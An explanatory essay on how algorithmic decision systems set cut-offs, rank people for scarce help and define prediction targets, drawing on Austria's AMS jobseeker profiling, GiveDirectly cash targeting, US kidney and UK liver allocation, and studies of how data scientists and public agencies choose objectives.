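Scores can also be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Suppose half of the 600 claims scored 0.30 come from people who filled in the form in a second language, and their mistakes on the form raise their scores. Only 10% of their claims are fraudulent, compared with 50% of the others. The overall rate is still 30%, so checking all 600 together would not reveal the error. With a cut-off of 0.2, the agency investigates all 300 second-language claimants, 270 of whom are honest. By its own weighting of the two errors, it should not investigate them, since the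 expected loss for each claimant is 0.9 if it investigates and 0.4 if it doesn't.

A badly measured target also causes problems for the choice of cut-off, because error weights chosen for predicting fraud do not suit a score that partly predicts who will ignore a letter.

### If the budget fixes the number of cases

Many agencies never choose a cut-off because they have staff for a fixed number of cases. If this agency can investigate 400 claims, it takes the 400 with the highest scores, and the cut-off falls somewhere between 0.30 and 0.60. Calibration then matters less, because the agency selects the same people as long as the scores rank the claims in the same order.

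The relative weight the agency gives the two errors no longer determines who gets investigated, but you can work backwards to the weight that would justify the result. A cut-off of t makes sense if a missed fraud is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful investigation. An agency that considers missed fraud four times as bad would want to investigate 1,000 claims. With staff for only 400, it acts as if missed fraud were at most about 2.3 times as bad. If staff cuts leave it able to investigate only 100, that maximum falls to about 0.7, even though nobody at the agency has decided that fraud matters less.

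Having too many staff can also distort the decision if managers expect to keep them busy. To carry out 2,000 investigations, the agency would have to add 1,000 claims that each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent. It would find about 20 frauds and investigate about 980 honest people, which is not justified under the weights of 1 and 4 it gives the two kinds of error. A budget is easier to defend as an upper limit on investigations than as a quota.

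### Do scientists have to weigh errors too?

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, and that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. So they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much stronger evidence before declaring a drug free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

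Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. He argued that a scientist could not settle on one cost of error, because the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it.

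Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. A pathologist risks overstating the danger by classifying them as tumours and understating it by not doing so.

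Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well for some developers. They can supply calibrated probabilities and let the deployer weigh the two kinds of error afterwards, as Ana's lender did. But the deployer has to act on those probabilities. The benefits agency must decide whether to open an investigation, and if it adds a milder response, such as a letter asking for documents, it needs two cut-offs instead of one. Jeffrey may be right that the statistician need not weigh the errors, but someone at the agency still has to.

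Douglas's point also applies to the developers. They train a fraud model on past cases that someone labelled as fraud or as honest mistakes. If investigators used the fraud label only when they had strong proof, the model's scores will be lower than if they had used it on suspicion. In deciding how much proof to require, the investigators weighed the two errors, and their judgment is now part of p. If the agency then sets a high cut-off to protect honest claimants, it may be making the same allowance twice, and it could not tell from the scores alone.

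### Two cut-offs for Austrian jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use two cut-offs to decide which jobseekers should get its most expensive help. The company Synthesis built the statistical model. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the system from technical papers, policy documents and the AMS's answers to official inquiries.

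The model predicted two outcomes, both of which excluded subsidised jobs.

| Group | Predicted outcome | Cut-off | Planned support |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prospects | At least 90 days' work within 7 months | 66% or above | Less, because they should find work anyway |
| Middle prospects | Neither cut-off met | None | Most of the costly programmes |
| Low prospects | At least 180 days' work within 24 months | 25% or below | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

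People under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. The AMS justified the plan by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of people with high or low prospects. The national audit office and the government had also pressed it to be more efficient as the number of jobseekers rose and its budget stagnated. By 2019 the ministry responsible was presenting the system as a way to save money and staff.

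The AMS chose the two time spans. Synthesis did not explain the choice, and Austria's ombudsman board criticised this omission. For the cut-offs, Allhutter and colleagues found two conflicting explanations. Synthesis wrote in 2018 that it had maximised the sum of sensitivity (among people who found work, the share the model had predicted correctly) and specificity (the same share among people who did not). The AMS said in 2019 that it had placed the cut-offs so that errors would fall in the middle group, which would leave fewer people without support by mistake.

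Some arithmetic supports the AMS's version. Maximising that sum counts each error as a fraction of the group it falls in. If 66 of 100 people find work, wrongly predicting failure for one of them counts as 1/66, and wrongly predicting success for one of the other 34 counts as 1/34. With these weights, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.66. If the scores are calibrated, the method always puts the cut-off at the overall success rate. Both published figures would therefore follow from it only if about 66% of jobseekers worked 90 days within seven months but only about 25% worked 180 days within two years. That is hard to believe, since anyone who worked 90 days in the first seven months would need only 90 more in the next 17. This is not conclusive, because the system consisted of 96 models for different kinds of jobseeker and lengths of unemployment.

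If the scores are calibrated, the cut-offs also imply how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A cut-off of 25% makes sense if wrongly placing someone in the low group is three times as bad as wrongly keeping someone out of it. A cut-off of 66% makes sense if wrongly assuming that someone will cope alone is about twice as bad as giving needless help. Neither explanation states these weights, although the AMS's at least points in the same direction.

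Synthesis reported the model's precision, which is the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. Precision was 80–84% for the high group and 81–91% for the low group, so between 9 and 19 of every 100 people in the low group found the work that the model had rated unlikely. Precision does not measure how many people who belong in a group were left out of it. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people, 30 of whom belong in the high group. A model that picks 30 people and gets 24 right has a precision of 80%, as does one that picks 10 and gets 8 right, but the first misses 6 of the 30 who belong and the second misses 22.

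Much of the public anger concerned gender. In the example model that Synthesis published, being female lowered the score by 0.14 before the score was converted into a probability. The effect of this deduction depends on which cut-off a woman is near. If it applied to both outcomes, a woman whose record would give a man a 67% short-term chance would get 64%, which would move her from the high group to the middle one and give her access to costly support. Another woman, whose record would give a man a 26% long-term chance, would get 23% and lose that access. The AMS defended the deduction as a reflection of the "harsh reality" of the labour market, but labour market conditions do not determine who should get help.

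The AMS also said that its advisers' own assessments had been more pessimistic than the software's. This is a fair point in the system's favour, because an adviser who sorts people by instinct also applies a cut-off, but one nobody can inspect.

The plan's main weakness was assuming that a person's chance of finding work indicates how much a programme would help. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for those with middling ones. Moving resources from the low group to the middle group did not bring the expected gains in efficiency. Adjusting the 25% cut-off would not fix this, because the AMS needed to predict how much its support would help.

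### The court cases

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when the AMS planned to make it compulsory for advisers, unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority argued that the law did not authorise this kind of profiling and that the system made automated decisions about individuals, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely prohibits. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because advisers would make the final decision.

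Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It agreed with the AMS that the law allowed the agency to use jobseekers' data to assess their prospects. But two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. An adviser's formal right to decide was therefore not enough to show that the AMS's score was not an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers would consider, or whether the score would in practice determine a person's group.

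On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their prospects, that they could correct the computed value, and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. The article also reports that people in the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training, a smaller loss than early descriptions suggested.

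The system never went into compulsory nationwide use, so the court based its confidence in the advisers largely on the AMS's instructions, training and monitoring. A study of a similar Polish system, cited by Allhutter and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt, because it found that staff hardly ever changed the computed classification. The litigation was about data protection and the advisers' role, so the courts did not have to decide whether 25% was a reasonable cut-off.

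The data protection authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The AMS has abandoned the project anyway. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the ban had forced it to delete everything it had developed for the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of around €2.5 million. He added that the AMS would not revive the system, and that anyone building one today would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

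## Ranking people when there is not enough for everyone

An agency that cannot give everyone its best help, such as Austria's employment service, can rank people by need (how badly they are likely to fare without help) or by benefit (how much difference the help would make).

Suppose a city wants to keep tenants from becoming homeless. Let Y₀ = 1 if a tenant with record X would lose her home without help, and Y₁ = 1 if she would lose it despite help. Then

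need = P(Y₀ = 1 | X)

benefit = P(Y₀ = 1 | X) − P(Y₁ = 1 | X).

The city has one place left in a support programme and three invented applicants.

| Applicant | Risk without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Gus | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Hana | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Fay gets the place if the city ranks by need, and Gus gets it if the city ranks by benefit. The programme would prevent 5 cases of homelessness among 100 people like Fay and 40 among 100 people like Gus. Someone who prefers Fay can argue that she is worse off than Gus, so any improvement in her prospects matters more. But this justifies choosing her only if each percentage point off her risk counts more than eight times as much as a point off Gus's.

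Benefit is harder to estimate than need. The city can estimate need from the records of tenants who got no help. To estimate benefit, it has to compare similar tenants with and without help, ideally in a randomised trial, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Liu and colleagues report that most deployed systems rely on models that predict risk, and this difficulty may be one reason.

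The city could also avoid prediction. If Hana applied first, a queue would give her the place and lower the risk of homelessness by 5 points, the same reduction as ranking by need. A lottery would give each of the three applicants an equal chance and lower the risk by about 17 points on average. The lottery does better here only because it sometimes picks Gus. If the people at highest risk also gained the most, ranking by need would do better than the lottery. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) suggests that lotteries and queues arguably offer a stronger form of procedural fairness, and gives charter school places as an example. It adds that people may find such rules unacceptable when some applicants need help far more urgently than others.

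### Cash for the poorest, or for those who gain most

A trial in rural Kenya provides unusually good data on how far need and benefit diverge. The charity GiveDirectly paid about $1,000, roughly three quarters of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in Siaya County. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) analysed 4,749 eligible households from 653 villages, only some of which received the money. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board. Interviewers surveyed the households beforehand and again 9 to 31 months after payments were due to start in their village.

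The team used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and whether it owned livestock, to predict how much it would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They made the first prediction with a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each divide households by their characteristics. They made the second with a causal forest, whose trees divide households into groups that differ most in the gap between those with and without the money. They split the data into five parts, predicted each part with models trained on the other four, and repeated the procedure 150 times. Then they labelled the half with the lowest predicted consumption "most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gain "most impacted". They did the same for assets and income.

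| Outcome | Level per person without the money, most deprived half compared with most impacted half | Gain from the money, most impacted half compared with most deprived half |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 45% lower | 64% larger |
| Assets | 84% lower | 22% larger |
| Income | 47% lower | 19% larger |

The differences in gains are much less certain than the differences in poverty. The team's preferred confidence intervals for the gains include zero for all three outcomes. A separate test found strong evidence that the effect on consumption varies between households, but no such evidence for assets or income.

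Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains from the money. Larger households were better off per person without the money and gained more from it, perhaps because a family with several working adults can spare one to start a business. Households with an elderly member tended to be poorer. Ranking by benefit would therefore shift money from many old people to larger households with more people of working age.

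To choose between the two rankings, someone has to decide how much more an extra dollar matters to a poorer person. The team used a standard formula in which the value of consuming y is (1 − e^(−αy))/α. An extra dollar then counts for e^(−αy), so a larger α puts more weight on the poorest. At α = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At α = 0.001, close to a Nairobi laboratory's estimate of people's attitudes to risk, a dollar counts 1.6 times as much for someone with $500 as for someone with $1,000.

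A planner choosing between the two halves would pick the most impacted until α reached about 0.012 for consumption and assets, or 0.010 for income. At 0.012, a dollar for the person with $500 counts about 400 times as much as a dollar for the other person. A planner who could pick any half of the households would mix the two groups. With consumption as the measure, 26% of her picks would come from the most deprived half at α = 0, and only 36% at α = 0.015. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude that ranking by deprivation alone makes sense in this setting only for a planner with extremely redistributive preferences.

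This conclusion depends partly on what the team counted as a gain. The two halves gained about equally on a food security index based on questions about problems such as skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues consider the index misleading because every household received the same sum, which bought less per person in a large family. When they measured each household's total food consumption instead, the most impacted half gained about twice as much. An agency that cares whether each person eats enough might still prefer the index.

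Ranking by benefit also requires a good estimate of benefit. When the team used ordinary regression to choose households, the regression predicted gains more than twice as large as those the chosen households actually made. An agency relying on these predictions would have believed it could both reach very poor people and achieve very large gains.

Another objection is that people may gain less because of the disadvantages that made them poor. Widows, for example, seemed to gain less from the grants. The team warns that favouring households with large gains could deepen existing inequalities, and suggests that people who gain less might need longer or different support. Everyone in the study was fairly poor, and the results cover a single payment and about two years, so another programme could face a different trade-off.

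### How the United States came to rank kidney patients

American transplant officials spent about a decade choosing between similar principles. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which Congress provided for in 1984, sets the order in which patients are offered kidneys from deceased donors. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on its kidney list.

Waiting time was then the main criterion, though nobody had designed the system that way. The original rule favoured close biological matches, but as anti-rejection drugs improved, the network gave matching less weight, which left waiting time dominant. OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* acknowledged that people might see ranking by waiting time as fair, but objected that some patients cannot survive a long wait. The rule also gave kidneys likely to last for decades to people unlikely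 to live that long, while younger patients received kidneys that wore out and had to rejoin the list for another.

The network began a review in 2003, and by 2008 was proposing to rank patients by "life years from transplant", the extra life a patient could expect from receiving the kidney. This benefit ranking favoured the young, who have more years to gain. The proposal met strong opposition at a public forum in St Louis in January 2009. David Robinson, who later told this history in the book *Voices in the Code*, describes one patient's objection in Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The patient had a hereditary kidney disease and had kept their kidneys working for longer through healthy habits, so they would be older when they needed a transplant and would rank lower.

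Another objection was practical. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals feared they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date.

The network's kidney committee then considered age matching, which would give priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after hearing in 2011 that the rule might break federal law on age discrimination because it treated age as a hard boundary. The remaining option was "longevity matching", which gives the patients likely to live longest priority for the longest-lasting kidneys. In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, the committee's chair, Friedewald (2013), showed the network's board how the options compared in simulations.

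| Rule | Projected gain in life-years | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years ranking with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life-years ranking | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

The network chose the last rule. By these projections, it gave up about two thirds of the gain from a life-years ranking, but the rule was simpler, carried less legal risk, and left people over 50 with more than half of the transplants. Simulations could estimate how much life each rule would save, but the committee had to decide how many life-years to give up to protect older patients' chances of a transplant.

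### What the compromise measures

Under the rule that took effect in late 2014, the best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant, although children, patients who are very hard to match and some other groups come ahead of them. The survival estimate uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Waiting time still matters for most other kidneys. A patient earns one point for each year of waiting, and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys earn extra points.

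The score ranks patients by how long they are expected to live after a kidney transplant, but does not subtract how long they could live without one. It therefore measures neither need nor benefit, and a 25-year-old who would also do well on dialysis can outrank someone for whom the transplant would make a bigger difference.

The committee had presented the formula as an alternative to ranking by age, and Friedewald told the board that candidates could qualify even at 50. A 50-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or an earlier transplant narrowly qualified. But 96.7% of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the favoured group, compared with 10.1% of those aged 46 to 55 and none of those over 55. Age still determined whether almost all of the youngest and oldest candidates qualified. The larger concession to older patients was limiting this priority to a fifth of kidneys.

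*Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise*, an article on the ethics of these proposals, treats compromise as appropriate when fully meeting one obligation would mean neglecting another. It describes efficiency as limiting the tragedy and equality as making what remains less offensive. This is a reasonable defence of a rule that combines the two, though it would also support many other ways of combining them.

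### When the waiting starts, and who gets skipped

Ranking patients by waiting time requires deciding when waiting begins. Before 2014, adults could earn waiting time only after joining the kidney transplant list, which disadvantaged people whose doctors referred them late. The new rule also counted earlier time on dialysis. Some commenters feared that this would give doctors less reason to refer patients early, but the committee refused to cap the credit because a cap would disproportionately harm minority patients.

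Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time when an estimate of their kidney function falls to a set level. A widely used equation gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same test results, so their waiting time started later. In 2023 the network required hospitals to restore the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study of 181,314 transplants that linked the change to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The gain was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, but rates have since begun to fall. Experts blame obstacles to getting on the list, which changing the order of the list cannot remove.

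Geography received less attention during the original debate. Each kidney went first to patients in the donor's local area, and waits varied widely between areas. After a New York patient sued over the same problem with lungs in 2017, officials began to replace fixed boundaries with circles around the donor's hospital. The network adopted a revised kidney policy in December 2019, and a letter from OPTN (2021) shows that critics were still contesting it just before it took effect. The network has also been designing a new points system. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes work on which attributes should earn points and on what scale, so the network will again have to set the weights.

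The ranking also matters less if the organisations that place organs depart from it. They sometimes skip patients on the list, for instance when they fear that a kidney will go to waste before anyone accepts it. In January 2026 a working group presented early ideas for dealing with this to the network's board, at a meeting that included discussion of doctors' discretion, geography and ethics (OPTN, 2026). The group was still reporting to the board in April, according to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the network. Patients can change the order too. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* notes that many turn down a kidney in the hope of a better one, so a simulation that ignored their choices could misjudge how many years a rule would save.

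### A liver score that favours older patients

Britain did adopt a benefit ranking, for livers. Until 2018, donated livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues recount in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since then, most livers have gone to patients on a national list in order of their Transplant Benefit Score. The national transplant service, NHSBT, defines this as

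score = expected survival over five years with this donor's liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

Unlike the American life-years proposal, which favoured the young, this score favours older patients. Suppose Iris, aged 30, would live 2 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while Jack, aged 65, would live 1 year without one and 15 with one. A transplant would give Iris 38 more years and Jack 14. But the score counts only the first five years, in which Iris gains 3 and Jack 4, so Jack ranks first.

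Researchers found this pattern when they applied the score to data from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe by standard measures. The formulas predicted nearly the same survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, they predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become urgent cases before their scores were that high.

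The researchers also thought that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the score less accurate at predicting how long people survive without a transplant. But deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term after the scheme began, and death rates evened out across age groups, so anyone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next few years has good reason to favor the score. Extending the horizon would help younger patients, but it would require predicting much further ahead and could eventually draw the same objections that older Americans raised about kidneys.

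### Strict order or fixed shares

Many agencies sort people into priority categories instead of ranking each person individually. Moon and Guha compare two ways of sharing out places between categories. Under strict order, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Suppose it has B places, category i contains nᵢ people, and S people are in higher categories. Each person in category i then has a chance of

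- 1, if S + nᵢ ≤ B
- (B − S)/nᵢ, if S < B < S + nᵢ
- 0, if S ≥ B.

The middle line applies to the category in which the places run out, and the model assumes that everyone in it has an equal chance. Under weighted shares, the agency reserves part of the budget for every category. If category i has weight wᵢ and all the weights add up to W, each person's chance is

min(1, wᵢB / (nᵢW)).

The two rules also differ in who loses when more people apply. Under strict order, a new applicant in a high category takes a place from people in lower categories. With fixed shares, a new applicant reduces only the chances of others in the same category.

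To compare social groups, suppose a town has 200 applicants for housing, 100 from Northside and 100 from Southside. Of the 100 urgent cases, 99 are from Northside and 1 is from Southside. The weighted rule reserves 70% of places for urgent cases and 30% for the rest.

| Places | Strict order: Northside | Strict order: Southside | Ratio | Weighted: Northside | Weighted: Southside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
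| 160 | 99.6% | 60.4% | 1.6 | 99.5% | 48.5% | 2.1 |
| 110 | 99.1% | 10.9% | 9.1 | 76.6% | 33.4% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 99 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 99 | 34.8% | 15.2% | 2.3 |

As places become scarce under strict order, the less urgent category loses them first. Nearly everyone from Southside is in that category, so the ratio between the two districts rises from 1.6 to 99. Under weighted shares, the ratio hardly changes because a cut reduces both categories' chances by the same proportion.

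Moon and Guha conclude that relative disparities under strict order can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. But in the table, once only urgent cases get places, further cuts leave the ratio at 99, and Moon and Guha's own derivation gives the same result. The ratio has no upper limit only in the sense that it would be higher if even fewer of the urgent cases came from Southside. Scarcity exposes the difference between the groups' presence in the top category, and the size of that difference determines the maximum ratio.

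The example with real population figures is much milder. It uses October 2024 shelter counts from a large North American city and a hypothetical policy that puts families ahead of single adults for permanent housing. Refugee claimants were more likely than others to be in families, so if 5% of people in shelters got housing, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get it, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official might dismiss a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but someone waiting for a home might notice that refugee claimants had a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults would cut that advantage to 13%.

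The model is deliberately simple. It covers one round of allocation, assumes no discrimination within categories, and leaves places unused if a category has more than it needs. It also does not count the harm the weighted rule does to the people with the most urgent needs. With 100 places in the invented town, strict order houses all 100 urgent cases, while the weighted rule turns 30 of them away and houses 30 less urgent applicants instead. That is hard to defend if "urgent" means that someone may die on the street, but much easier if it reflects a difference of a few points on an unreliable questionnaire.

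## Who makes these choices: managers, data scientists, vendors and public bodies

Patients and doctors could comment on the American proposals for ranking kidney patients, but most objectives get far less scrutiny. In a company, a manager usually sets a broad goal, and data scientists turn it into something they can predict from the available records. A public body often buys a system from a vendor that has already made those choices.

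### How a "good" lead became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas describe how a company's goal became a target variable. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers and executives, and produced over 400 pages of notes.

One project was for a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score or little credit history. It sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

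At first the staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed the definition to a person the dealer could finance. Since each dealer had its own approval process, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

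CarCorp did not have the data for this. It processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to do so. The staff turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the data scientists would have to predict the rest. Even the scores it had were ranges, such as 476–525, and different suppliers divided the ranges differently. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent.

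The business analysts then found a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so a good lead came to mean one with a score above 500. The data scientists no longer had to reconcile all the ranges, only those around 500. But many leads fell in the 476–525 range, and the best models could sort these only slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

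Changing the target would have affected who heard from a dealer. With the matching approach, someone with a credit score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had financed similar people, whereas with the credit-score approach CarCorp might never have passed on their details. But matching would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the credit-score approach might have sent them people they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is obviously fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics, and that the available data, costs and business needs shaped the target far more than anyone's moral views.

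Every version was meant to keep dealers as customers. None of the definitions Passi and Barocas describe took account of whether the loan would be good for the borrower. This was not necessarily hostile to borrowers, who had asked to hear from dealers and often had few other ways to get credit. But a dealer may gladly finance a borrower at an interest rate she will struggle to pay, and neither target would have counted that against the match.

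### What data scientists want from a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose targets. They identified five criteria:

- validity, or how well the target captures what the team cares about
- predictive performance
- simplicity, which makes a model easier to explain and maintain
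- portability to other places and institutions
- the time, money and data that the target requires.

The data scientists were often flexible about validity, especially when they thought little was at stake. Several were stricter about predictive performance. One required a score of at least 0.7 on a common measure, the area under the ROC curve. A score of 0.7 means that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people set firm limits on performance because they can express it as a single number, whereas they have to judge validity from several kinds of evidence.

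When a model predicts its target poorly, a team may choose a different target. One data scientist who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, which proved hard to predict, then switched to kidney function because it was closely related to the biological measurements they already had. This also made the new target controversial, because the inputs were so close to the definition of the outcome that a good score might not show that the model had learned anything useful. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but said they would worry more about it in a clinic.

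Others combined several measures into one target. One data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, so they predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores and looked at the difference:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores.

If a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4 and she earned 2.9, her result is −0.5, which suggests a poor work ethic. The data scientist found that the results closely matched which students later stayed and graduated. But a student who was ill, or who worked nights to support her family, could also get −0.5. The university may be able to predict dropouts well from these results, but it would be a mistake to treat a low result as evidence of laziness.

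Teams also borrow measures from earlier projects. One team building software to mark essays on a scale of one to six adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the field. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get one. The researchers who established the measure as standard had not considered students who would keep rewriting. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a six.

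The list has no separate criterion for the interests of the people being scored, although some participants did consider them. One decided against extra tests for schoolchildren because they would take time away from lessons. The study was small and drew on the researchers' professional networks, so it is better evidence of how data scientists choose targets than of how often they make each kind of compromise.

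### When software suggests the target

Software can now quickly train a model for each of many possible targets. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on how this affects people's choices. The participants were 48 university students with some training in machine learning. They had to choose a target for a model that would identify students whose studies or mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

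Participants could use one of ten survey answers as the target, or combine two so that a student fit the target if either applied. This gave them 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity (the share of students fitting the target whom the model identified).

Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One of the four made no suggestions, and the other three ranked the possible targets by sensitivity, by relevance to the stated goal, or by both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal.

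People who got no suggestions, or suggestions ranked by sensitivity, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those without suggestions tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones with higher sensitivity. When the software showed relevance scores, people chose targets that were more relevant by over one standard deviation. Participants described their final choices as "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used, so they may not have noticed how much relevance they had given up.

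Guo and colleagues judged relevance with the same scores that some participants had seen, but they found the same pattern when they used the participants' own judgments. A more serious limitation is that they had picked survey answers for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted. They also acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway than students.

A relevance score can be no better than the goal someone enters. If a CarCorp analyst had entered "people whom dealers will finance", the software would have favoured targets that suited dealers.

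### Buying a system with its objective already set

A public body that buys a finished system may have no part in any of these decisions. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, even though the design may settle questions of policy. Procurement rules are mainly meant to secure fair competition, honest dealing and good value. Federal law exempts contracts from the public procedures that agencies must follow when adopting many policies, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. A claimant who thinks the software predicts the wrong thing therefore has no way to object at this stage.

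Mulligan and Bamberger describe how the US Department of Agriculture used software to look for fraud in the food stamp programme. In 2002 the department barred several shops that served mostly Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps, after the software flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought a lot at once, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Someone had assumed that fraud looks the same in every community. The department had treated the choice between one model for everyone and separate models for different groups as a technical decision, but it was a policy decision.

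Agencies may not know the objective of a system they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which researchers requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and substantial details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would measure its success.

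More recent interviews suggest that cities still have trouble getting answers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, spoke to 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not develop their own AI. They found that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender, in which a city publishes its requirements and compares bids. Employees can buy cheap software with a purchasing card, accept a free or donated tool, or join a contract that another government has already signed. Free tools can also harm residents, but cities set spending limits on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones.

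Even in a formal purchase, a city may have little influence over the vendor. Some vendors refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. Cities also had to sign a contract before using paywalled software, and some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One recalled negotiating over whether the vendor would pay if someone sued the city for bias.

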